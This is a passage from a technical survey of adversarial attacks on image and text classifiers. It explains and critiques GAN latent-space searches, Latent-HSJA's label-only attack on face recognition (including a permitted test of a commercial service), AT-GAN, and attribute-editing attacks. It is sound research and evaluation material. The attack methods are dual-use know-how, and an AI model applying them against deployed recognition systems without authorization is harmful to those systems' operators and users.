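AdvGAN adds a perturbation to an existing image. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) instead search among the images that a GAN can produce. They find the latent code that corresponds to a given image, change the code slightly, decode it and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. The search uses only the predicted label, so it also works on models without gradients, such as random forests.

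Dan Hendrycks and colleagues later gave the term "natural adversarial example" a second meaning by using it for ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. These photographs don't need to be checked for realism, but they form a fixed set, while a latent search produces new images for each classifier being tested. Good accuracy on ImageNet-A is therefore no evidence that a classifier would withstand a latent search. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), for example, still uses the older meaning.

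### Finding the code for an image

Zhao and colleagues first train a Wasserstein GAN on unlabelled data, using the slope penalty described in the background section. For MNIST, they use 60,000 images of digits and codes of 64 numbers, with each number drawn from a standard normal distribution.

The generator $G$ only turns codes into images. To alter a particular digit, the attacker also needs the code that would produce it, and finding that code is known as GAN inversion. Zhao and colleagues train a separate network for this, the inverter $I$, with the loss

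$$\min_I \; \mathbb{E}_x\|G(I(x)) - x\| + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(z, I(G(z)))\big], \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

The first term measures how far a real image is from its reconstruction after encoding and decoding. The second term measures how well the inverter recovers a random code from its decoded image. For images, $\mathcal{L}$ is the $\ell_2$ distance. Without the second term, the inverter could map real digits to codes that the generator rarely received in training.

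The natural adversarial example for $x$ is then

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z - I(x)\| \;\text{ subject to }\; f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x).$$

$z^*$ is the code nearest to the code of $x$ that decodes to an image with a different prediction. The condition compares the two predictions without using the true class, so the method can run without labels. As a result, $x^*$ can also be an image that the classifier gets right after getting $x$ wrong.

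### The two search algorithms

Iterative stochastic search works outwards from the code $z' = I(x)$ in thin shells, starting with radius $r = 0$:

1. Draw $N$ random codes whose distance from $z'$ is between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$.
2. Decode each code and query the classifier on the image.
3. If every prediction equals $f(x)$, increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and repeat. Otherwise, return the closest code that changed the prediction.

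For images, Zhao and colleagues set $\Delta r = 0.01$ and $N = 5{,}000$. The average distance for their random forest was 1.24. Reaching that distance takes $1.24 / 0.01 = 124$ rounds, or 620,000 queries for one image. They measured the 1.24 with their faster algorithm, so 620,000 is an estimate of how many queries the slower one would need. For the convolutional network LeNet, with an average distance of 1.61, the same calculation gives 805,000 queries.

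The faster algorithm, hybrid shrinking search, starts with a wide range of distances and narrows it. Suppose it samples from 0 to 4 and the closest code that changes the prediction lies at 2.2. It samples again from 0 to 2.2 and finds one at 1.5. If sampling from 0 to 1.5 finds nothing, the lower limit moves to the midpoint, and the next samples fall between 0.75 and 1.5. Once the limits are less than $\Delta r$ apart, the algorithm checks thin shells just inside the best distance so far and stops after a set number of failures in a row. Zhao and colleagues report that it gives similar results about four times faster, which would reduce the estimate for the random forest to about 155,000 queries.

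A code of 64 independent standard normal numbers has a typical length of $\sqrt{64} = 8$, and two unrelated codes lie about $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$ apart. A step of 1.24 is therefore much shorter than the distance to an unrelated image's code. If the step is spread evenly across the coordinates, each one moves by about 0.16 standard deviations.

Random sampling gives only an upper bound on the distance in the definition, and in 64 dimensions the bound can be loose. Suppose the boundary between two predictions is flat near $z'$ and lies at distance $d$. A step of length $R$ in a random direction crosses the boundary only if its component towards the boundary is at least $d$. That component is typically about $R/8$, and the largest among 5,000 random directions is only about $0.45R$. The search would then first succeed when $R$ is a little over $2d$, so a reported distance of 1.24 could correspond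 to a true distance of about 0.6. An attacker who can follow gradients through the classifier and the generator might need a much smaller change than the search finds.

### Digits, buildings and sentences

On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues attacked a random forest of five trees (90.45% test accuracy) and LeNet (98.71%). The changes affected recognizable parts of the digit. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet read it as a 3. The examples that fooled the random forest usually stayed closer to the original shape than those that fooled LeNet.

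They then used 64 × 64 colour photographs of churches and towers, 126,227 of each, with codes of 128 numbers. To change a prediction from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower. The last change makes it doubtful that the classifier was wrong, because the image now contains a tower. The classifier was also weak, with an accuracy of 71.3% on a task where guessing would give about 50%, so many of its original predictions were already wrong.

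Sentences need an extra stage because words cannot change by imperceptible amounts. An autoencoder turns each sentence into a list of continuous numbers, and two more networks convert between that list and a Gaussian code of 100 numbers. Zhao and colleagues trained the system on 570,000 sentence pairs and tested it on textual entailment, where a classifier labels a premise as entailing a hypothesis, contradicting it or neither ("neutral"). They changed only the hypothesis.

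One premise describes a man grilling, and the original hypothesis is that he is walking his dog. All three classifiers correctly answered "contradiction". When the search changed the hypothesis to "The person is walking a dog", one switched to "entailment", a clear error. A second case is less convincing. The premise describes a man walking among large trees, and the hypothesis that he is lost in the woods is neutral. The most accurate classifier switched to "contradiction" for "The man is lost in a bed", which most readers would accept as correct. The least accurate one wrongly answered "contradiction" for the original hypothesis, then switched to the correct label, "neutral", for "The man is lost at the woods". Both changes satisfy Zhao and colleagues' definition, but a person would not consider either new answer an error.

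The translation experiment used Google Translate as of 15 October 2017. A translation has no class label, so the researchers wrote probing functions that test the output for a chosen property. One checked whether the German contained the verb *stehen* ("to stand"). The search met this condition by changing an English sentence about people sitting into one about people standing, which was translated correctly. Another probe checked for English sentences with two verbs whose translation had only one. The search found "People sitting in a living room eating", where the German fused "eating" and "living room" into a single noun and lost the verb. This is a fault in the translator, but Zhao and colleagues give only examples and don't report how often such faults occur.

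### Latent distance as a robustness score

Zhao and colleagues also use the distance $\Delta z = \|z^* - z'\|$ to compare classifiers. They count a classifier as more robust if its prediction changes only after a larger step in the latent space. The table gives the results for 100 digits and 1,260 sentences. The fourth column gives the share of inputs on which each classifier needed the largest step of any classifier tested.

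| Task | Classifier | Average distance | Largest step | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random forest | 1.24 | 22% | 90.45% |
| MNIST | LeNet | 1.61 | 78% | 98.71% |
| Entailment | Word embeddings | 0.12 | 15% | 62.04% |
| Entailment | LSTM | 0.14 | 18% | 69.60% |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 0.26 | 66% | 89.04% |

Within each task, the more accurate classifiers needed larger steps. In a small pilot study, people also judged the random forest's examples to be closer to the originals than LeNet's. The distances for digits and sentences are not comparable because they come from different latent spaces.

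To test the pattern more widely, Zhao and colleagues trained 80 MNIST classifiers that differed in layer size, regularization and amount of training data. Average distance again rose with accuracy. They conclude that a tester could use the distance to evaluate a black-box classifier without labelled data. The evidence supports this for conventionally trained digit classifiers that share one generator.

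The correlation is much weaker evidence that the distance measures robustness. A tester who has labels can measure accuracy directly, so a robustness score is useful only if it separates classifiers of similar accuracy. Comparing the 80 classifiers does not test this, because they did not differ in adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues' results for shifted digits show that accuracy can be a poor guide to robustness.

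A classifier can also get a high score because its predictions depend too little on the image. One that predicts "3" for every input has about 10% accuracy on MNIST, but no step in the latent space changes its prediction. The iterative search would never end, although Zhao and colleagues describe both algorithms as guaranteed to find an adversarial example. Less extreme cases, such as the certified model that kept its old label on Tramèr and colleagues' edited digits, would also raise the score.

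### What the distance depends on besides the classifier

The search starts from the inverter's code, so the inverter's errors affect the result. If the classifier already gives the reconstruction $G(z')$ a different label from $x$, the search succeeds in the first shell and returns a distance near zero. The classifier then looks extremely fragile, even though the inverter may have failed to preserve the digit. A tester can catch this by checking that $f(G(z')) = f(x)$ before the search begins. Zhao and colleagues found that adjusting each code further, with the generator fixed, improved their examples.

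The generator also limits which errors the search can find. If it cannot produce a 7 with a crossbar, the search cannot find crossed 7s that the classifier misreads. GANs can miss parts of their training data, and Zhao and colleagues had to balance the sizes of the generator, critic and inverter carefully to avoid collapse, where the generator produces too little variety. The average distance may therefore be large only because the generator cannot produce the images that the classifier gets wrong.

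Even two generators that produce the same images can give different distances. For example, a twist of the latent space can rotate two of the 64 coordinates about the origin by an angle that grows with their distance from it. Gaussian codes remain Gaussian after this twist, so a generator that first untwists each code produces the same images with the same frequencies as the original, and the GAN objective has the same value for both. But the codes for two images may be close together for the original generator and far apart for the new one. The score depends on the classifier, generator and inverter together, so comparisons between classifiers are meaningful only when the generator and inverter stay the same.

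The remaining weakness is that searching the latent space can change an image's true class. Serban and colleagues describe the usual assumption that the images of one class lie on a connected, low-dimensional surface. Moving along the surface changes features such as rotation, while moving to another surface can change the class. Zhao and colleagues' generator takes no class label, and its latent space contains all ten digits, so a path can lead from a 3 to an 8 through ambiguous shapes.

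Zhao and colleagues assume that a small enough step keeps the class, and acknowledge that a large one may change it. They reply that FGSM has the same problem when $\varepsilon$ is large. But a tester sets $\varepsilon$ in advance, whereas the iterative search continues outwards until the prediction changes. The problem is therefore worst for the best classifiers. A perfect classifier's prediction would change only where the digit itself changed class, so every change the search found would be correct.

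### Latent-HSJA: attacking face recognition with labels alone

*Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) reduced the number of queries and moved to large face images. Its method, Latent-HSJA, also needs only the predicted label, but is targeted. It starts from a photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target person and gradually makes it resemble a source photograph of someone else.

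The generator is StyleGAN2, which passes the random code $z$ through a mapping network to obtain an intermediate code $w$, and then builds the image from $w$. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), which uses a related generator, explains that editing $w$ is preferable because changes to $z$ can affect the image erratically. Na and colleagues search an extended version of $w$ that consists of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers.

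Na and colleagues considered two main kinds of GAN inversion. One uses gradient descent to find a separate code for each image, and the other trains an encoder, much like Zhao and colleagues' inverter. Some systems combine the two. Optimizing a code for each image caused severe overfitting, which can make the attack fail, so Na and colleagues used an existing encoder called pSp.

With $w_{\text{src}}$ as the code of the source photograph, the attack solves

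$$\min_{w_{\text{adv}}} \|w_{\text{adv}} - w_{\text{src}}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(w_{\text{adv}})) = t.$$

The attack applies HopSkipJump (HSJA), an existing pixel attack, to the latent codes. A binary search between the current code and $w_{\text{src}}$ finds a point close to the boundary of the target class. The attacker tries many small random changes at that point, reverses the sign of those that lose the target label, and averages them all to estimate which direction leads further into the target class. The code moves in that direction, and another binary search brings it closer to the source.

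Every accepted code keeps the target label, so the success rate is always 100%. The useful measure is how closely the result resembles the source after a given number of queries. The table shows this for a network that recognizes 307 people. SIM is a face-similarity score (higher is better), and LPIPS is the distance between a network's internal features for two images (lower is better).

| Queries | SIM, pixel HSJA | SIM, Latent-HSJA | LPIPS, pixel HSJA | LPIPS, Latent-HSJA |
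|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

Latent-HSJA does better with few queries, but pixel HSJA does better on both measures by 20,000 queries. Na and colleagues suggest starting with the latent attack and finishing with a pixel attack. Their comparison favours Latent-HSJA because they compare its results with the encoder's reconstruction of the source photograph, but compare pixel HSJA's results with the photograph itself. Latent-HSJA's scores therefore leave out any difference between the photograph and its reconstruction. They also tested only images that kept their predicted label after encoding, which avoids the false near-zero distances described above but excludes the encoder's worst failures.

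Na and colleagues report that some images were poor even when the latent vector $w_{\text{adv}}$ was very close to $w_{\text{src}}$ in latent space. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports a different problem in a visual comparison with a very small budget of 360 queries per image: Latent-HSJA left traces of its starting image, which belonged to another class. The true class of such a mixture is uncertain.

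Na and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service, with the company's permission. They used about 20,000 queries per image, which cost about $20 at their quoted price of $0.001 per query. At that price, 620,000 queries with Zhao and colleagues' iterative search would cost $620. Over five pairs of photographs, the average SIM was 0.694 and the average LPIPS 0.125, both worse for the attacker than on their own network. They conclude that the service is more robust, but five pairs are few, and the service distinguishes more than 10,000 people, which makes a targeted attack harder.

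### Adding the latent change to the original photograph

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, criticize Latent-HSJA for its reconstruction errors, its low-dimensional search space and its reliance on generators for one subject, such as faces. They use an autoencoder trained on ImageNet and add only the decoded difference to the original photograph:

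$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + G(z) - G(z_s), \qquad z_s = I(x),$$

where $I$ is now the autoencoder's encoder and $G$ its decoder. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.80 in the photograph and 0.70 in the reconstruction, and a change to the code raises the decoded value to 0.75. Latent-HSJA would output 0.75, which includes the reconstruction error. Khine and colleagues' method adds the change of 0.05 to the original and outputs 0.85. If the code does not change, the photograph does not change either.

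Khine and colleagues also claim that the method expands the search space from $k$ dimensions, the length of the code, to as many as $2k$. Their theorem proves only that the set of differences $G(y) - G(x)$, in which both codes can vary, has dimension at most $2k$. The attack on a given photograph keeps $z_s$ fixed, so the available images are a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs, with no more dimensions than before. The improvement more likely comes from removing the reconstruction error.

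In targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the method reached a structural similarity of 0.906 to the original image after 5,000 queries, compared with 0.569 for pixel HSJA. But the final image no longer comes directly from the decoder, so it is not guaranteed to look natural. The method is closer to a pixel attack that uses a decoder to choose its perturbations.

### Searching without a starting image

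A tester who only wants to know where a classifier fails does not need to start from a photograph, and can therefore do without an inverter. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, begin with a population of random codes for a generator that also receives a class label $k$. They select high-scoring codes, combine parts of them, add random changes and repeat for 400 generations. Their more successful scoring function is

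$$f_2(z) = \big(1 - |p_1 - p_2|\big) + \big(1 - p_k\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and $p_k$ is its probability for the requested class. The first part is high when the classifier hesitates between two classes, and the second when it gives the requested class a low probability.

This function can score a correct prediction higher than an error. Suppose the requested digit is a 3. If the classifier gives probabilities of 0.51 to 3 and 0.49 to 9, its prediction is correct and the score is $0.98 + 0.49 = 1.47$. If it gives 0.98 to 9 and 0.02 to 3, it is confidently wrong, but the score is only $0.04 + 0.98 = 1.02$. A score based on how much more probable the top wrong class is than $k$ would avoid this problem.

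Of all the images generated during the search, 35% received a wrong label on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR-10. These figures count every image from every generation, so they are not success rates in the sense used for AdvGAN. Later images often descend from earlier successes, so many may be near-duplicates. The number of attacks also varied greatly by digit, with 108,399 for 3 and 1,698 for 9.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh compared their evolutionary method with a local search that used the same number of evaluations. They report improvements of 21.64% on MNIST and 26.65% on CIFAR-10, but they divided the difference in attacks found by the evolutionary method's total. Relative to the local search, the evolutionary method found about 28% more attacks on MNIST and about 36% more on CIFAR-10.

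The true class of the generated images is the main uncertainty. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all of them, but describe no study that tested this. Such a check is especially important because the scoring function also rewards the generator's mistakes. If a requested airplane looks like a bird, a good classifier gives "airplane" a low probability, so the latent code scores well.

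Software-testing research has used StyleGAN to find which visible features cause errors. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) identifies the coordinates of the style code that differ most between correctly and incorrectly classified images, then looks for the smallest change to them that causes an error. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) changes single features. In one example, a classifier correctly reported that a face had no glasses, but missed the glasses once the generator added them. A developer can learn more from such a result than from a count of errors, and a person can check it easily.

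The choice of codes also affects the quality of the test images. Truncation pulls codes towards the average, which usually makes the images more typical but less varied. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) compared random truncation with a method that mixes codes and uses binary search to approach the classifier's boundary. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the mixing method detected more faults, and its images were more varied and more often valid.

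In *ATLAS-AL*, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) try to map whole regions of errors with only 650 queries for each pair of source and target classes. Their search needs the classifier's output probabilities. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from a latent code how strongly the classifier will favour the target class. In each round, it makes some queries near the predicted edge of an error region and others inside it, then refits the model. A second model, trained on separate queries, corrects the Gaussian process's errors.

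On an ordinary MNIST classifier, the search found an average of 174 adversarial images per pair and succeeded at least once on 95% of pairs. SignHunter, an existing attack that Gibson and colleagues adapted as a baseline, found an average of 255 and succeeded on every pair, but its images formed tight clusters. The search's images were spread more evenly, which can reveal a cause that the errors share. When an ImageNet classifier labelled images from the class "stingray" as great white sharks, every image in the set showed open ocean, which suggests that the classifier relied on the background.

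Random sampling also worked surprisingly well in these tests. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it found at least one apparent success for 85% of class pairs, with an average of 10.9 successes in 650 images. That is about 1.7% of images for one particular wrong class. Added up over all nine wrong classes, it would be roughly 15% of images, which could be little more than the network's ordinary error rate plus the generator's own mistakes. Testers who report results from a latent search should also report how many apparent errors random codes produce with the same number of queries.

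## Generating or editing whole images of a chosen class

Zhao and colleagues' generator takes no class label, so their search can turn a 3 into an 8. Other attacks are designed to fix the class in advance. Some use a class-conditional generator to produce new images of a chosen class, such as the digit 3, and search for one that the target model misclassifies. Others start from a photograph with a known label and change a feature that should not affect the class, such as hair colour.

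### Searching with a class-conditional GAN

Song and colleagues use the auxiliary classifier GAN described in the background section, with generator $g(z,y)$ and auxiliary classifier $c$. The attacker chooses a source class $y_s$, which people should see, and a target class $y_t$, which the target model $f$ should output. All the networks stay fixed during the attack. Gradient descent changes only the code, to lower

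$$L = L_{\text{fool}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{near}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{class}}.$$

The three terms are

$$L_{\text{fool}} = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z,y_s)), \qquad L_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\}, \qquad L_{\text{class}} = -\log c(y_s \mid g(z,y_s)).$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ and $c(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities the two classifiers give to class $y$, and $z^0$ is a random starting code of $m$ numbers.

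The first term, $L_{\text{fool}}$, falls as the target model becomes more confident in the wrong class. Without it, nothing would steer the search toward images that the model misclassifies. $L_{\text{near}}$ penalizes moving any number in the code by more than $\epsilon$ from its starting value. Song and colleagues warn that without this term, the search might produce the same image for a class from every starting code. $L_{\text{class}}$ rises as the auxiliary classifier becomes less confident in the source class. Without it, the search could lower $L_{\text{fool}}$ by generating an image that really does look like the target class.

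Suppose the source is a 3 and the target is an 8, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\lambda_1 = 50$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$. At the starting code, the target model gives 8 a probability of 0.05, so the loss is $-\log 0.05 = 3.0$. Moving every number in the code by 0.12 raises that probability to 0.60 and lowers the loss to $0.51 + 50 \times 0.02 = 1.51$. Moving every number by 0.20 might raise the probability to 0.90, but the loss would be $0.11 + 50 \times 0.10 = 5.11$. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the smaller move. If the search fails to produce the target label after a set number of steps, it restarts from a new random code.

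This example uses the values from Song and colleagues' targeted attack on MNIST. They set $\lambda_2$ to zero in every MNIST run, so the auxiliary classifier played no part in those searches. Its label term was active only for house numbers and faces, with a weight of 100. At that weight, a fall in the auxiliary classifier's confidence from 0.99 to 0.90 adds about 9.5 to the loss. They report no experiment that removes the terms one at a time. The label term could fail if the auxiliary classifier and the target model make the same mistakes, and Song and colleagues only hypothesize that the two are relatively uncorrelated.

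A second version of the attack adds a small amount of noise to the generated image:

$$x = g(z,y_s) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau).$$

The search adjusts $z$ together with $\tau$, which has one entry per pixel. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the noise changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$. If we replaced the generator with a list of test images and kept $z$ fixed, the attack could adjust only the noise and would be much like PGD.

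Song and colleagues also argue that when the target model and the requested label disagree, the target model is more likely to be wrong than the generator. They prove a limit on the average change per output of a random linear function with bounded, independent weights. The limit is lower for a function with few inputs and many outputs, like a generator, than for one with many inputs and few outputs, like a classifier. But trained networks do not have independent random weights, and a small average change in pixels can still turn a 4 into a 9. The argument makes the attack's success plausible, but confirming it still requires asking people what the images show.

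### Results on certified classifiers

The main test used two certified MNIST classifiers, one from Raghunathan and colleagues and the other from Kolter and Wong. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 untargeted adversarial candidates for each digit, without added noise, and five paid workers labelled each candidate by majority vote. The attacks succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively, but far less often for the digit 1. The classifiers are certified to misclassify at most 35.0% and 5.8% of digits, respectively, when no pixel changes by more than 0.1. These bounds are for test images according to the paper's text, but for training images according to its table.

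These results do not contradict the certificates, because a certificate covers only the images within 0.1 of a particular digit, and a newly generated digit can lie outside every such region. Song and colleagues say that they consider a different threat model and so have not broken the defence.

The percentages also measure different things, because the certified rate is a share of ordinary digits, while the attack's success rate is a share of images that had already fooled the classifier. The search discards the rest. If 100 starting codes yield 20 misclassified images, and people see the requested digit in 17 of them, the success rate is 85%, although only 17% of the starting codes led to a confirmed adversarial example. Song and colleagues do not report how many starting codes their searches needed, so their result does not show how hard either classifier was to fool. It does show that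 many confirmed errors exist and that the generator usually drew the requested digit.

### House numbers, faces and transfer

Song and colleagues then ran targeted attacks on three adversarially trained classifiers. One was the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The other two were trained on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled female or male. The attack rates again include only images that people confirmed belonged to the requested class.

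| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | PGD success | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Adding noise helped on SVHN but not on the other two datasets. The PGD rates come from untargeted attacks within a norm limit and count all attacked images, so the gap between PGD and the latent search does not directly measure their relative strength.

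The attacker also had more data than the defender. Song and colleagues trained the GAN on every available image, including the test images, but trained the classifiers only on the training images. For SVHN, the GAN had 630,420 images and the classifier had 73,257. The researchers justify this difference by assuming that an attacker can collect many images. Because the GAN saw the test images, some successes could be near-copies of test images that the classifier would have misclassified anyway. To rule this out, a tester can train the generator only on the classifier's training data, or compare each success with its nearest test image.

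Song and colleagues measured transfer by testing other classifiers on the confirmed digits that fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network. Without noise, an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture classified 95.1% of them correctly, so most of the errors were specific to the attacked network. Accuracy fell further on the certified classifiers, from 95.8% to 77.1% for Raghunathan and colleagues' and from 98.2% to 84.3% for Kolter and Wong's.

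With noise, the accuracy of Kolter and Wong's classifier fell to 63.0%. The 35.2% reduction claimed in the paper's introduction refers to this case. The noise could change each pixel by 0.3, three times the certified limit, so the new digit shapes alone did not cause the 35-point fall.

### AT-GAN: training the generator to produce errors

The latent search has to run separately for every image. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, remove that step by changing the generator instead of the code. They first train an ordinary class-conditional GAN. They then copy its generator, $G_{\text{orig}}$, and continue training the copy, $G_{\text{att}}$, against a fixed target model with the loss

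$$L = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[H\big(f(G_{\text{att}}(z,y)),\,y_t\big)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big\|G_{\text{orig}}(z,y) + \rho - G_{\text{att}}(z,y)\big\|_2.$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is small when the target model outputs the wrong class $y_t$. The other term keeps the new image close to the one the original generator produces from the same code and label. The random noise $\rho$ is limited in both size and the number of pixels it changes. After training, any random code gives a candidate adversarial image in one pass.

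AT-GAN took 0.2 seconds to produce 1,000 images for an MNIST network, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for the latent search. As with AdvGAN, AT-GAN's time excludes generator training. The table shows the success rates that Wang and colleagues measured against networks with iterative adversarial training.

| Target network | PGD | Latent search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
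| MNIST model A | 5.9% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| MNIST model B | 36.2% | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| MNIST model C | 9.6% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| MNIST model D | 81.1% | 44.5% | 99.7% |
| CelebA CNN | 11.4% | 89.8% | 99.6% |
| CelebA VGG | 10.7% | 81.6% | 97.8% |
| CelebA ResNet | 10.5% | 90.6% | 98.5% |

AT-GAN has the highest rate in every row, and it also led on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, against the same defence. But Wang and colleagues describe no human labelling in their evaluation. If $G_{\text{att}}$ produced a readable 8 when asked for a 3, the target model's correct answer of 8 would count as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues note that the latent search needs human evaluation, and their own method needs it for the same reason. As indirect evidence, they plotted AT-GAN's images together with real ones so that similar images appeared close together. The classes formed separate groups,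 whereas the images from other attacks mixed the classes.

Wang and colleagues call their images "non-constrained" and describe them as a wider category than unrestricted adversarial examples. That claim depends on their narrower restatement of the earlier definition, which adds a requirement that the code be near a starting code. AT-GAN also constrains the $\ell_2$ distance between its image and the original generator's, but a small distance does not reliably preserve the class, as Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9 showed.

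A theorem in the paper states that as the distance between the two generators' images shrinks to zero, their image distributions become the same. But at zero distance, the attack generator would output the same images as the other generator, and the target model classifies most of those correctly. The theorem therefore does not show that the attack generator's images can be both realistic and adversarial.

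Which method's images transferred better depended on how the target model was trained. AT-GAN images made for a CelebA CNN fooled an undefended VGG network 63.7% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the latent search. When the VGG network had undergone iterative adversarial training, the latent search did better, fooling it 38.8% of the time compared with 17.6% for AT-GAN. A tester who cannot access the target model would therefore learn more from trying both methods.

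### Editing named attributes

An attacker who edits a real photograph starts with a known label. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) uses networks that change named attributes of a face, such as glasses, age or skin tone. One of these, a Fader Network, trains an encoder to remove the attribute from its encoding of the face, so the decoder has to take it from a separate number. Another, AttGAN, is trained so that the edited image shows the requested attributes and an unedited reconstruction stays close to the original.

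The attack adjusts the attribute numbers $a$ and holds the photograph, the editing network and the classifier fixed. With $\tilde{x} = G(x,a)$ and $i$ as the original class, it lowers

$$\max\big(0,\; f(\tilde{x})_i - \max_{t \neq i} f(\tilde{x})_t\big),$$

which reaches zero when another class has at least as high a score. The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, but that version would already be zero for a correctly classified face.

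Joshi and colleagues attacked a classifier that labels CelebA faces as female or male, with a reported accuracy of 99.7%. They tested the attack on 500 test photographs and compared the result with a simpler method that tries ten random edits of each face and keeps the one with the highest classification loss.

| Editing network | Attributes changed | Accuracy after optimized edit | Accuracy after random edits |
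|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network | Glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader Network | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| AttGAN | Glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

More attributes generally made the attack stronger, and the same was true for an age classifier. But random edits caused far more errors than optimization with five AttGAN attributes. The classifier therefore kept 70.4% accuracy under that optimization because the search was poor, not because the classifier was robust. Testers should always run the random comparison, since it takes little compute and can expose a poor search.

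Joshi and colleagues also compared their attacks with pixel attacks, including PGD, which reduced accuracy to 26.2%. They allowed PGD to change each pixel by up to 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, enough to replace almost the whole photograph, so the remaining accuracy probably reflects poor settings. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether attribute edits are stronger than pixel changes.

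The larger doubt is whether the edits change the true class. Glasses should not change whether people see a woman or a man, but a moustache, different eyebrows or another nose might. An edit meant to change only age can also alter other features, because editing networks do not separate attributes perfectly. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that separating them is difficult and report no test of how people classified the edited faces. Their 1% accuracy means that the classifier's output still matched the original label for 1% of the edited faces, but people might also classify some of the other 99% differently from the original label.

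### Blending features instead of changing the attribute

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, edit one attribute at a time but optimize a much more detailed change. They use StarGAN, an editing network that first encodes a face and an attribute setting as a feature map, a grid of internal values, and then decodes that map into an image. Let $c$ be the original attribute setting and $c'$ a setting with one attribute changed, such as hair colour. The attack blends the two feature maps:

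$$x^* = G_{\text{dec}}\big(\beta \odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c) + (1-\beta)\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c')\big).$$

The tensor $\beta$ has a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every value in the feature map, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If one feature is 2.0 in the original map and 4.0 in the edited one, a weight of 0.3 gives $0.3 \times 2.0 + 0.7 \times 4.0 = 3.4$. The attack optimizes these weights and penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring positions. The photograph, the chosen attribute change and all the networks stay fixed.

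The task was face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person by measuring the distance between its internal representations of them. The attack edits a photograph of one person to try to make the system match it to a specific other person. Qiu and colleagues tested 1,280 identities and 17 attributes, mainly facial expressions and hair colours.

The experiment shows that the errors came from blending the features, not from changing the attribute itself. At a threshold that accepts about one in 1,000 pairs of different people, optimizing a single number for the strength of the attribute succeeded on 0.08% of attempts against one network and at most 0.31% against the others. Making the full edit without optimization also succeeded in at most 0.31% of cases, even when success with any of the 17 attributes counted. Blending the features succeeded in about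 100% of cases. A person who dyed their hair would therefore be unlikely to fool these systems, although the attack images are named after that attribute.

This seems to conflict with Joshi and colleagues, who caused many errors by changing only the attribute values. But they just had to switch a face between two classes, and some of their attributes are related to those classes. With Fader Networks, they also let the values range from −3 to 3, far outside the usual range of 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Qiu and colleagues had to make a face match a specific person, used attributes chosen to preserve identity, and stayed between the original and edited settings.

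At a stricter threshold of one false match in 10,000, the average success rate against a ResNet-101 was 76.6% per attribute. The rate was 100% when success with any one of the 17 attributes was enough, and 19.8% when all 17 had to succeed. The 100% figure counts the best of 17 attempts, so it is not comparable with the success rate of an attack that makes only one. Edits such as opening the mouth slightly worked less often than changes to skin tone, which suggests that the network was more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour.

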